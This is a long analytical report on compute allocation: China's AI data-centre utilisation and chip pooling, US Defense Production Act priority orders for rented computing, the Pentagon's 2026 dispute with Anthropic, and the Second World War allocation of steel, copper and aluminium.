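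By mid-2026, the complaint was a shortage of computing power. Chinese users were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) a day, over 1,000 times as many as two years before. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said the company had never had quite enough computing power. Tencent had spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not buy enough chips. On the same newspaper page, *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (王 and 杨) reported that the founder of an AI infrastructure company put average use at the country's AI centres below 60 percent.

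Both accounts can be right, partly because "utilisation" has several meanings. Suppose a hall has room for 10,000 chips and holds 7,500, and customers rent 6,000 of those but run them a fifth of the time. The landlord could honestly report 75 percent utilisation, the chip owner 80 percent and the customers 20 percent. The rented chips would do the work of 1,200 chips running constantly, or 12 percent of what the hall could hold.

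The assumption that customers use a fifth of the capacity they rent is plausible. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the reporters that ordinary customers rarely use more than 20 percent of a GPU's capacity in a single application. He compared it to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. In the example above, the provider has only 1,500 chips to offer, although rented time equal to another 4,800 chips goes unused. Charging for the amount of work done instead of by the month would free some of that time.

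In September 2026, the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* that only seven Chinese provinces had filled more than 75 percent of their racks.

In Zhengzhou, the site of a core node of the supercomputing internet, a vice-president at the local subsidiary of Sugon, a computer manufacturer, said that spreading work between centres and across quiet hours had raised use from under 50 percent to full load, according to *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature. The method is plausible, but the speaker's company sells the technology, and one network's success is weak evidence about the centres outside it. Official minimum levels of use also give local governments a reason to choose the definition of use that produces the highest figure. Automatic readings could limit that if the ministry set one definition for everyone.

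Some idle centres are also the wrong size. According to the 2025 study, training a large model from scratch requires a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while centres with a few hundred PFLOPS suit smaller models and everyday use.

### Why different chips are hard to pool

Chinese centres run more than ten kinds of AI chip. Each has its own software for translating a model into instructions and its own way of exchanging data with neighbouring chips. An identifier lets a customer find Huawei's chips, but a developer moving a model to them from Nvidia's may still have to rewrite parts of the code, replace calculations that run badly on the new chips, and test the results again.

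Mixing different chips within one training run is harder still, because the chips regularly stop to combine their results. Suppose 1,000 chips run at full speed and another 1,000 at half speed, and each gets the same share of the work. The fast chips have to wait for the slow ones, so the group does the work of 1,000 fast chips, not the 1,500 you would get by adding up their speeds. Giving the slow chips less work recovers some of the loss, but requires software that can divide the model unevenly and adjust when a machine slows down. The ministry's 2025 plan includes research on training with mixed clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

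Pooling works better for inference, which means running a finished model. Each request needs only one machine or a small group, so a platform can send one question to Huawei chips and the next to Nvidia's if both have a working copy of the model. Tong hoped more Chinese chips would become available for inference. If most demand moves from training to inference, as the 2026 report on computing services forecasts, scattered and mixed capacity will become more useful.

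### Distance and data

The main hubs can reach each other in 20 milliseconds or less. A chatbot's user will not notice that delay, but chips within a cluster exchange data in millionths of a second.

Bandwidth is a second obstacle. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, a full set of updates at 16 bits each comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Two sites would need 16 seconds to send it once over a link of 100 gigabits per second. A training run makes many thousands of updates, so the chips could spend most of their time waiting. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, though this may slow the model's learning.

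Moving the data to the chips also takes time. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of video north from Shenzhen over the same link would take about 22 hours at full speed. Tong warned that having the data in the south and the computing in the north wastes a lot of resources.

Better cables are reducing these costs. Fang said that renting a 100-gigabit link between Jinan and Beijing cost 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from more than a million two years earlier. China Telecom and Huawei have tested training across sites about 100 kilometres apart, with a delay of 1.1 milliseconds. But the tests with the shortest delays connect sites within one region, while much of the spare capacity is in the far west.

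### Whether Alibaba and Tencent take part

China's industry ministry wants to connect the "public" computing capacity of the country's leading providers by the end of 2026. Its explanation of the plan, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (工业和信息化部, 2025), describes capacity from different owners that users can look up and use. "Public" seems to mean capacity that companies offer to outside customers, whoever owns it, so the plan would not cover the chips that Tencent keeps for its own products.

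Alibaba and Tencent are among the five largest sellers of AI computing services in China, but there is little public evidence that they let a state platform allocate their chips. The 2026 report on computing services describes cloud companies moving towards open platforms and joining coordinated dispatch, but it gives no quantities and doesn't name any companies that have done so. Alibaba sells its newest capacity in Inner Mongolia through its own cloud service, according to Global Times' *China's first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab*. Tong discussed the national network separately from Tencent's efforts to use its own chips well.

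State companies have the larger role in the expansion plans. *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, The Insider's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres, most of which China Mobile and China Telecom would operate. The sum excludes spending by Alibaba and Tencent. An official at the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, has given a figure of 4 trillion yuan for the five years to 2030 and expects non-government investors to provide most of it. Either way, private companies can build substantial capacity without placing it under state dispatch.

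Fang argues that customers should combine chips from different providers themselves. A company training a model could rent some chips from DataCanvas and some from a rival, join them over the new high-speed links and decide where each task runs, because the customer cares most about the cost. Officials have partly accepted this view, and the NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. In a severe shortage, however, a hospital or a ministry would have to outbid other customers for the same chips, since neither the identifiers nor the monitoring gives it priority.

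## Priority orders under the United States Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In a shortage of computing power, an American defence official can therefore have an order filled first, an option that China's published rules do not give its ministries. The abandoned cluster rule relied on the survey power in section 705, which is in a different part of the Act.

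The Bureau of Industry and Security applies Title I to industrial goods and services through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is a routine part of defence buying and can be used without a war or emergency. The bureau's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a set of training slides, estimates that the Pentagon puts priority ratings on about 400,000 contracts a year. Contractors pass the ratings on to their own suppliers in about 400,000 more contracts.

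The Act has always had an end date, and Congress has lately extended it a few months at a time. Congress renewed it in November 2025, after the previous date had passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It has since extended the Act twice more, most recently in a stopgap budget law that moved the date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). Unless Congress acts again, Title I will lapse that day. The clause that protects suppliers from claims has no end date, and the Pentagon could probably keep rating military orders under the Selective Service Act of 1948, which the same rating system also implements.

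### How a rated order works

A rated order is a contract or purchase order with four required elements: a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the system's rules. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. The rating combines a rank, either DO or the higher DX, with a code for the programme, so DO-A1 is a lower-ranked order for aircraft.

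| Order | Comes ahead of | Normal time to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| DX | DO and unrated orders | 10 working days |
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days |
| Unrated | Nothing | No limit |

In an emergency, the buyer can demand an answer much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) allows as little as six hours after a disaster, or 12 hours when one is imminent. Five federal departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, may place rated orders for approved programmes. Only the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can currently approve DX ratings.

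Any company in the United States must accept a rated order for something it normally supplies. It may not charge higher prices or impose different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet.

A company may also refuse a rated order outright in a few cases, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It can refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item or service ordered. It can also refuse to supply something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share it sold. A firm that has never rented out its AI chips would therefore have a good reason to refuse an ordinary rated order, however many chips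 it owned.

A supplier that accepts a rated order must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill that order. For example, a company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order must place a DO-A3 order for the semiconductors. The chipmaker then has to move that order ahead of its unrated ones, and so on down the supply chain.

### An order for 10,000 accelerators

Suppose that on Monday 1 June a cloud provider receives a DX-rated order for the use of 10,000 AI chips, or accelerators, in one data centre for 30 days from 1 July. It has until 15 June to answer. The data centre has 40,000 working chips, and the provider expects this position on 1 July:

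| Use of the chips | Number | Effect of the new DX order |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold | 3,000 | The provider uses these first |
| The provider's own AI models | 9,000 | May have to yield |
| Customers with unrated reservations | 20,000 | May have to yield |
| A defence contractor with a DO order | 5,000 | Yields only if the chips above are not enough |
| A missile programme with a DX order | 3,000 | Does not yield, because its rank is equal |

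A rated order displaces others only as far as necessary to meet its delivery date. The provider needs 7,000 chips beyond the unsold ones and can take them from the 29,000 that it uses itself or has committed under unrated reservations. The defence contractor would lose chips only if the new order were for more than 32,000. If the order were for more than 37,000, the provider would have to reject the delivery date and offer a later one.

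The 20,000 reserved chips have no special protection, because a reservation is an unrated order even if the customer paid a year in advance. The rules also do not appear to require the provider to stop its own work before it breaks a customer's reservation. The provider has an incentive to displace customers, since the Pentagon will pay about what they paid, whereas pausing its own models would drive away users or delay its research.

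The displaced customers could not recover their losses from the provider, because the Act gives it a defence against claims for anything it does to comply. If they had been paying $2 per chip-hour and had to pay $3 elsewhere, replacing 7,000 chips for 30 days would cost them about $5 million extra. They could try to argue that the provider did not need to break their contracts because it could have paused its own work. The 2014 rule's cost analysis concludes that swapping one order for another probably causes "no net loss". This is a fair description of the supplier's position, but the analysis leaves out the displaced customers.

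### What the order cannot force

The order cannot make the provider supply chips earlier than the Pentagon needs them, or more than it needs. It also can't create capacity. A supplier needs special permission to use a rating for production equipment, so without it the provider can't pass its DX rating to Nvidia to get 10,000 new chips ahead of other customers. The regulation defines production equipment as capital equipment that costs at least $2,500, lasts more than a year, and is used to make goods or furnish services. A server full of AI chips clearly meets that definition.

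The rating also would not get the data centre more electricity, because Commerce's system does not cover energy. The provider or the Pentagon would have to ask the Energy Department, which has its own priority rules.

The power also does not apply outside the United States. If the Pentagon wanted to own the chips, it could send a rated order to Nvidia, which would have to put it ahead of the hyperscalers' orders. But Nvidia could not pass a binding rating to the factory in Taiwan that makes them. By 2014 the Pentagon had arrangements that let it request priority from companies in six countries, not including Taiwan: Australia, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A rated order would therefore mostly change who received the chips that Nvidia already expected from the factory.

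### When a provider says it is full

Since the Commerce Department has no register of computing capacity, the Pentagon would depend heavily on the provider's answer. A provider that preferred its commercial customers might reply that it could not deliver before October. The Pentagon could then ask the bureau for "special priorities assistance". The bureau can use its section 705 powers to obtain the provider's records, which should show whether chips were free or in use on unrated work. But the Pentagon might have found another supplier by the time the bureau finished investigating.

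Wilfully refusing a rated order carries the same maximum penalty as wilfully failing to report under section 705. The $10,000 fine is small compared with the value of using 10,000 chips for a month, about $14 million at $2 per chip per hour. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If the court grants one, continued refusal is contempt of court, a much more serious threat to a large company. A European chip factory, by contrast, faces a fine that grows with each day it delays.

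### Priority, allocation and requisition

A priority order changes the sequence in which a company serves its customers. Allocation lets the government decide how a company, or a whole industry, divides what it has. The 2014 rule provides for three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived.
- A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it, such as diverting a facility to another use.
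- An allotment caps the amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular use.

A set-aside could require every large cloud provider to keep 5 percent of its chips ready for the Pentagon. A duty to supply compute quickly needs such a reserve, but the order need not provide any payment for the idle chips. A directive could go further and tell a provider to stop a training run. Barnett and Scher's proposals for halting dangerous AI work would need such a power, though the government would have to justify the directive as a matter of national defence.

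Commerce may use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt civilian supply for a long time. It must write a plan that estimates the effect on the civilian market, and it must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, it also needs a finding, approved by the President, that the material is scarce and essential to defence and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship.

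The United States last allocated materials on a large scale during the Korean War, when ratings and quotas governed steel, copper and aluminium. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security could find no record of having taken an allocation action "in decades". Other agencies have used Title I more recently. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. Nobody has much experience allocating a service as varied as computing.

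Requisition, in which the government takes the machines or their use outright, would go further. Title II of the Act once allowed it, but Congress let the power lapse in 1953. Other laws still allow narrower forms of requisition. Under the Selective Service Act, for example, the President can take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That law refers to plants that produce articles and materials, so it does not clearly apply to a data centre that sells computing time.

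### Does the Act reach rented computing?

There is a strong argument that priority orders can cover rented compute. The Act refers to services and facilities as well as materials, and the regulation defines an "item" to include any product, technical information, process or service. Renting out chips by the hour is a service. According to Rozenshtein, the government already regularly uses its priority power to buy software and information technology services.

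A provider could object that the regulation excludes certain communications services, which come under a separate executive order. This exclusion might apply to the cables between data centres. But "communications service" is a poor description of renting processors, and a provider that advertises computing by the hour would struggle to persuade a court otherwise.

The government's power is less clear for broad allocation. The condition about scarcity and hardship applies to a "material", and the regulation repeats that word. This could mean that the government cannot control the general distribution of a service such as computing. It could also mean that the government can do so without meeting the condition, since the Act separately allows it to allocate services. When the bureau explained the rule, it added "or service" in square brackets, which suggests that it would apply the same test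 to both. That would be sensible, but the text does not settle the question.

The Pentagon might order an unusual service, such as 10,000 chips in a hall that no other customer can enter, with only security-cleared staff and no connection to the provider's normal network. A provider that already sells such a service must accept the order, but one that does not can object that it does not perform that service. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. Recent Supreme Court decisions support his argument, because the court has been sceptical when agencies find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws.

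### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A provider that receives its usual price has little to claim. Displaced customers are in a worse position because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year during the First World War. The court refused compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. A company that lost its reserved chips to a rated order would face the same reasoning.

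A provider under a set-aside would probably have the strongest claim, because it would have to leave chips idle and might never receive an order for them.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Act came closest to being tested against an AI company in February 2026. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

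Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the next day that the Pentagon was most likely demanding the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could describe this as the same product on different terms. The rules let a company refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but they also let the Commerce Department override that refusal. The government could also rely on allocation, which the President may carry out "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

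Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government. Bullock, the lawyer who had defended the legal basis for the cluster reports, thought neither side was certain to win.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon would have started from a better position. The Act's definition of services also includes developing critical technology, so the government could have argued that retraining was covered.

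Retraining also raises the issue of compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, an order to train it to stop refusing to help with mass surveillance might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this goes. The argument would be of little use to a cloud company that only rents out chips, because letting the Pentagon use them does not seem to express a view.

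The government did not carry out its threat. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would limit defence contractors' use of its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein had already observed that calling a company a supply chain risk is hard to reconcile with a compulsory order, which presumes that the company's product is essential to national defence.

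As a result, no court ruled on what Title I can require of an AI developer. The threat may still have helped the Pentagon. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Baker has noted that having a power available can be enough to get results in negotiation. A cloud provider that received an informal request for chips would know that a rated order could follow.

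### A wider idea of national defence

In 2026 the administration made much more use of another part of the Act, Title III, which lets the government pay companies to expand production. In April the President issued several determinations on energy. One declared natural gas pipelines, processing and storage essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Another covered petroleum production, refining and logistics. It waived some of the Act's requirements and authorised the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to make purchases and support projects, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

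In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that experts doubted the money would lower fuel prices. Refineries were already running at full capacity, and bringing idle units back takes months. Funding for new data centres would also be slow to add capacity, because they take longer to build than most emergencies last.

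These measures offer money and compel nobody, so they are weak evidence that the government would demand computing ahead of other customers. But they show how broadly a president can interpret "national defense". If petrol refining qualifies, AI computing would qualify more easily, because the Pentagon uses it directly.

Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Defenders see the Act as central to rebuilding the industrial capacity the country would need in a war. They can add that Congress included energy production in the definition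 of national defence, and that wars in Iran and Ukraine have disrupted oil supplies. Grabow's objection is stronger against the choice of projects than against the inclusion of energy.

The Pentagon's plans for AI computing also rely on funding. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. If the government owned the machines, it would not have to displace anyone's reservation in an emergency, although a rated order could still help the Pentagon get the chips sooner.

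A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Act to 2031 and let the President use the Title I priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A draft of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also stop the government from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no matching bill.

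The emergency condition might not restrain a determined president much, since dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force at once. It could disrupt the Pentagon's ordinary ratings more, since most of the hundreds of thousands it uses each year have nothing to do with an emergency. A rated order for 10,000 chips would be allowed only if the computing would help address a declared emergency, and the cloud provider would have a new ground for challenging the order.

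## Wartime allocation of steel, copper and aluminium in the United States

Rated orders are older than the Defense Production Act. American officials began giving priority ratings to special military orders in the summer of 1940, and relied on them during the Second World War to steer scarce metal to weapons factories. That system broke down in the spring of 1942. The government replaced it first with the Production Requirements Plan, under which federal officials decided how much metal each plant could buy, and then with the Controlled Materials Plan, under which each agency received a total amount of metal and divided it among its own contractors. Both plans depended on users' reports of their own needs, which users had good reasons to exaggerate.

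### When every order was urgent

The first ratings used the letters A, B and C, each with ten grades, and a factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2. Officials tended to give every contract an A-1, because nobody could then blame them for a late delivery. Contractors could extend their rating to anything they thought they needed for the work, so their suppliers' order books filled with A-1s too.

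In November 1941 officials split the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later they added AA and AAA above those, so an order with the best rating of early 1941 ranked below several newer ratings. Historians call this "priorities inflation". Today's system has only two ratings, DO and DX.

The ratings also had no end date and did not limit how much metal a buyer could take. Suppose a mill can make 100,000 tons of steel in a month and holds A-1 orders for 150,000. Those orders go ahead of the rest, but the rating does not determine which 50,000 tons must wait. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war effort (1946), describes a rating in this period as only a "hunting license". A committee in Washington was already dividing the main metals among agencies every quarter, but the officials who issued ratings did not keep within those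 shares.

The volume of war orders made this much worse. Military and other agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the American economy had produced in its best earlier year. TIME reported that essential uses of steel came to 117 percent of the country's maximum capacity. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week. Merchant shipyards took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft makers. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, says that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed for short periods that summer and autumn.

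### One form for every plant

The War Production Board, which had taken charge of industry in January 1942, made the Production Requirements Plan compulsory that June. A few manufacturers had used it voluntarily since the previous December. Each plant listed its products and their ratings, its unfilled orders, its stock of metal and how much metal it would need each month. The Board's staff added up the requests and compared them with the national supply. A committee decided how much each programme would get, and the Board then cut the plants' requests and authorised each plant to buy a set amount over three months.

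The advantage was that one office could match the metals to each other and to existing stocks. Suppose a pump maker asks for 100 tons of steel and 20 tons of copper, and already has 30 tons of steel in its yard. If the Board can spare only 10 tons of copper, the firm can make half the pumps and needs 50 tons of steel. It already has 30, so the Board authorises 20 more. With a high rating, the firm might have bought all 100 tons and left most of it unused.

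According to *Defensive War*, the order covered about 30,000 plants. *Full Tide of War* gives a figure of about 10,000 larger war contractors and says the compulsory stage began in October. Either number meant a lot of paperwork for an office that was still hiring. *Victory*, the Office of War Information's official weekly bulletin, reported at the time that applications for the last quarter of 1942 were due on 10 August. In case the replies came late, the Board let firms order part of what they had asked for, so some metal could leave the mills before the Board had decided who should have it.

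Many firms could not fill in the form accurately. A maker of components seldom knew where its products would end up, and the average manufacturer did not know how much of each metal went into which rated item. Critics also warned that a plant making a vital part for a bombsight could close if Washington lost its form.

The armed services complained instead that the Board divided the metal according to the orders that plants held when they filed their forms. If the Army decided in November that it needed more trucks and fewer tanks, the tank makers would already have the steel for December. The plan's defenders replied that new contracts would bring their own allotments and that the Board would hold back a reserve for emergencies. The services had a stake in the outcome, because the plan would have replaced the rating system that they largely controlled.

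The plan did reveal large excess stocks. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), *Wartime Production Controls* (Novick, Anshen and Truppner, 1949) blamed the plan's disappointing record on a staff that was too small and had too little time to organise, and on opponents inside the Board. The Board announced a replacement about a month after the October quarter began, so the plan had little chance to improve.

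### Allotments that travelled with the contract

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had come to the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, presented the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. It drew on Britain's system for allocating steel, a proposal from automotive engineers to issue contractors with warrants for materials, and the armed services' demand for a fixed share of each metal. The Board would control only carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and would allot them to "claimant agencies" such as the War Department, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply. The plan started with seven agencies, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) listed fourteen by the following August.

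Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe this as a retreat from detailed planning. Under the Production Requirements Plan, officials in Washington had set each plant's share of a much longer list of materials. Now the agencies chose among their contractors, who in turn chose among their suppliers.

The last quarter of 1943 shows how an allotment moved. The Board expected the mills to supply 15.4 million short tons of carbon steel, and the agencies asked for 19.6 million. The Board's Requirements Committee allotted them 16.7 million. (The contractors and tonnages in the next paragraph are invented.)

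A tank builder needs 12,000 tons of steel to meet its schedule, but the War Department can give it only 10,000, so the department has to cut the schedule by a sixth. The tank builder keeps 7,000 tons for its own work and divides the other 3,000 among its suppliers. A firm that makes track links gets 400 tons, along with an allotment number that identifies the programme and the month. The firm writes that number on its order to a steel mill, which accepts the order, ships the steel and reports the shipment to the Board. If the firm cheated, for example by ordering 500 tons on its allotment of 400, it would risk a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum penalty as for refusing a rated order today.

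Some manufacturers sold standard goods to so many customers that nobody could trace their steel to one agency. These "Class B" producers applied directly to the War Production Board. According to the Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), they had to file a separate application for each class marked on an official list.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the Board's figures for the whole quarter. Steel is in millions of short tons and the other metals are in millions of pounds:

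| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies asked for | Board allotted to agencies | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The Board allotted about 9 percent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, apparently to keep them under pressure to produce as much as possible. This did little harm, because agencies and contractors did not use all their allotments. The supply estimates were close to actual production, so the mills could fill nearly all the orders that contractors were entitled to place.

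### Why agencies asked for too much

An agency that expects the Board to cut its request has an obvious reason to raise it. If it needs *N* tons and expects to receive a fraction *s* of whatever it asks for, it should ask for

*N* ÷ *s*.

In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies received about 85 percent of the carbon steel they requested. An agency that needed 1 million tons and had foreseen this would have asked for 1.18 million. But if every agency did the same and the supply stayed fixed, each would receive only 72 percent of its request, and the next time an agency that needed 1 million tons would ask for 1.38 million. Requests would soon depend more on how the agencies expected the Board to behave than on how much steel they needed.

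*Full Tide of War* gives plenty of evidence that agencies padded their requests before the plan began. Supply officers overestimated how much steel a tank needed, how many spare parts an army would use and how early they needed delivery. The Board found steel in some shipyards that the builders could not use for 18 months, while escort vessels for fighting submarines were urgently needed. The agencies' programmes for 1942 added up to about $60 billion, but the Board's experts thought that industry could produce only about $40 billion. Industry produced about 10 percent more than the experts had estimated, which was still far less than the programmes required. Some of the excess came from President Roosevelt's decision to set very high targets.

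The official history's solution was to have staff with no programme of their own review each request. They could compare the steel an agency claimed per tank with the amount a tank contained, or the requested delivery date with the date of the next shipment overseas. Such a review needs engineers as well as clerks.

Padding of requests continued under the Controlled Materials Plan. The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, which allocated certain aluminium shapes to aircraft makers, kept what Novick, Anshen and Truppner called a "double set of books". Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this to mean that the office overstated its needs to get a larger allotment. The War Production Board allotted less than the office had requested, but the office did not cut its production plans as it should have. Its stated needs matched actual production only after two quarters.

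### Why three metals, and where they fell short

The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium but not rubber, glass or labour, because the Board expected control of the three metals to be enough to direct the rest of the economy. *Full Tide of War* compares the metals to a rudder. Almost every weapon needed at least one of them, in amounts that a manufacturer could not easily change. A truck programme that received 85 percent of its steel could build about 85 percent of its trucks, so it would need only 85 percent of the tyres, engines and workers.

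The method worked less well for components. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed but lack valves or motors, which were still ordered under the old ratings. A supplier with too many orders at the same rating had to fill them by date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship a year away from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed urgently. The Board responded in February 1943 by taking control of delivery schedules for the scarcest components. In June it added a scheme that traced each part to the ship or tank that needed it, but abandoned it the following February because the paperwork had made it unworkable.

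Even the metals were not uniform. Charles Wilson, who ran production scheduling at the Board, reportedly complained that Eberstadt's side was supplying aluminium in sizes and shapes that factories could not turn into aircraft parts. A total in pounds did not show this mismatch, and a total in H100 equivalents can hide a similar one.

### Whether the plan deserved the credit

The best-known case for the Controlled Materials Plan comes from a 1951 history by the journalist Eliot Janeway. He credited the plan with the rise in US munitions production from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. The Army's official historian and several textbooks agreed. So did Rockoff in a 1984 book, and his later paper lists him among the "mistaken majority".

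Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual totals are too coarse. The plan began partially in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, and monthly figures show that munitions output had by then reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. They also looked for months when the growth of total output changed. It sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and output began to decline after December 1943, but they found no change when the plan started. In a separate test that allowed for unemployment, growth was about 1.2 percentage points a month faster under the plan, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero.

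The metals were also becoming easier to get. In the month Eberstadt announced the plan, the trade magazine *Steel* ran the headline "Steel Supply 'Definitely Easier'" (Penton Publishing, 1942). Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because orders were falling. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel the Board allotted them. They may have held some of the rest as an emergency reserve, but they would hardly have left so much unused if steel had still been desperately scarce.

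The plan might have had an effect before it began, if firms had prepared for it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because the Board had little credibility by then and a warning of future rationing gives firms a reason to hoard. The plan might also have saved metal without raising output. Labour productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak, but most of that probably came from building long runs of the same ship. The yards' steel stocks reached their lowest point in August 1943 and then rose, whereas they should have stayed low if the plan had stopped the yards from hoarding.

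Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which high profits and wages drew firms and workers into war production. Rockoff, in *Price and Production Controls in World War II*, also stresses that the factories the government and industry began building in 1941 and 1942 needed time before they could produce much. This delay explains the timing of the surge better than Janeway does, but it explains less about how the new factories got enough metal, which they did partly because officials cut the programmes. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion on 12 November, ten days after Eberstadt's announcement and months before any mill received an allotment number. *Full Tide of War*, though favourable to the plan, acknowledges that all the controls would have been futile without such cuts.

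The timing therefore rules out the plan as the cause of the surge, but it cannot show what the plan would have done in early 1942, when steel was short and the agencies were fighting over it. The Board could not have introduced the plan quickly. Eberstadt's files, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff consulted, deal almost entirely with the difficulty of finding experienced people to run it, and Nelson, the Board's chairman, dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan had started.

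The War Production Board kept the plan until the end of the war, although its *War Production in 1944* (1945) says that by 1944 the country had largely solved its materials problem and might face surpluses. Historians still disagree about the plan's effect on particular weapons. Alan Milward suggested in 1977 that without it there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. A more recent book by the economic historian Alexander Field, summarised in Econlib's *Wartime Economic Planning*, found that a lack of landing craft severely hampered Allied operations even with the plan. Both may be right, since a shipyard that received its full allotment of steel could still be short of other parts, such as valves.

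## Computing capacity and aircraft kept available to governments by agreement

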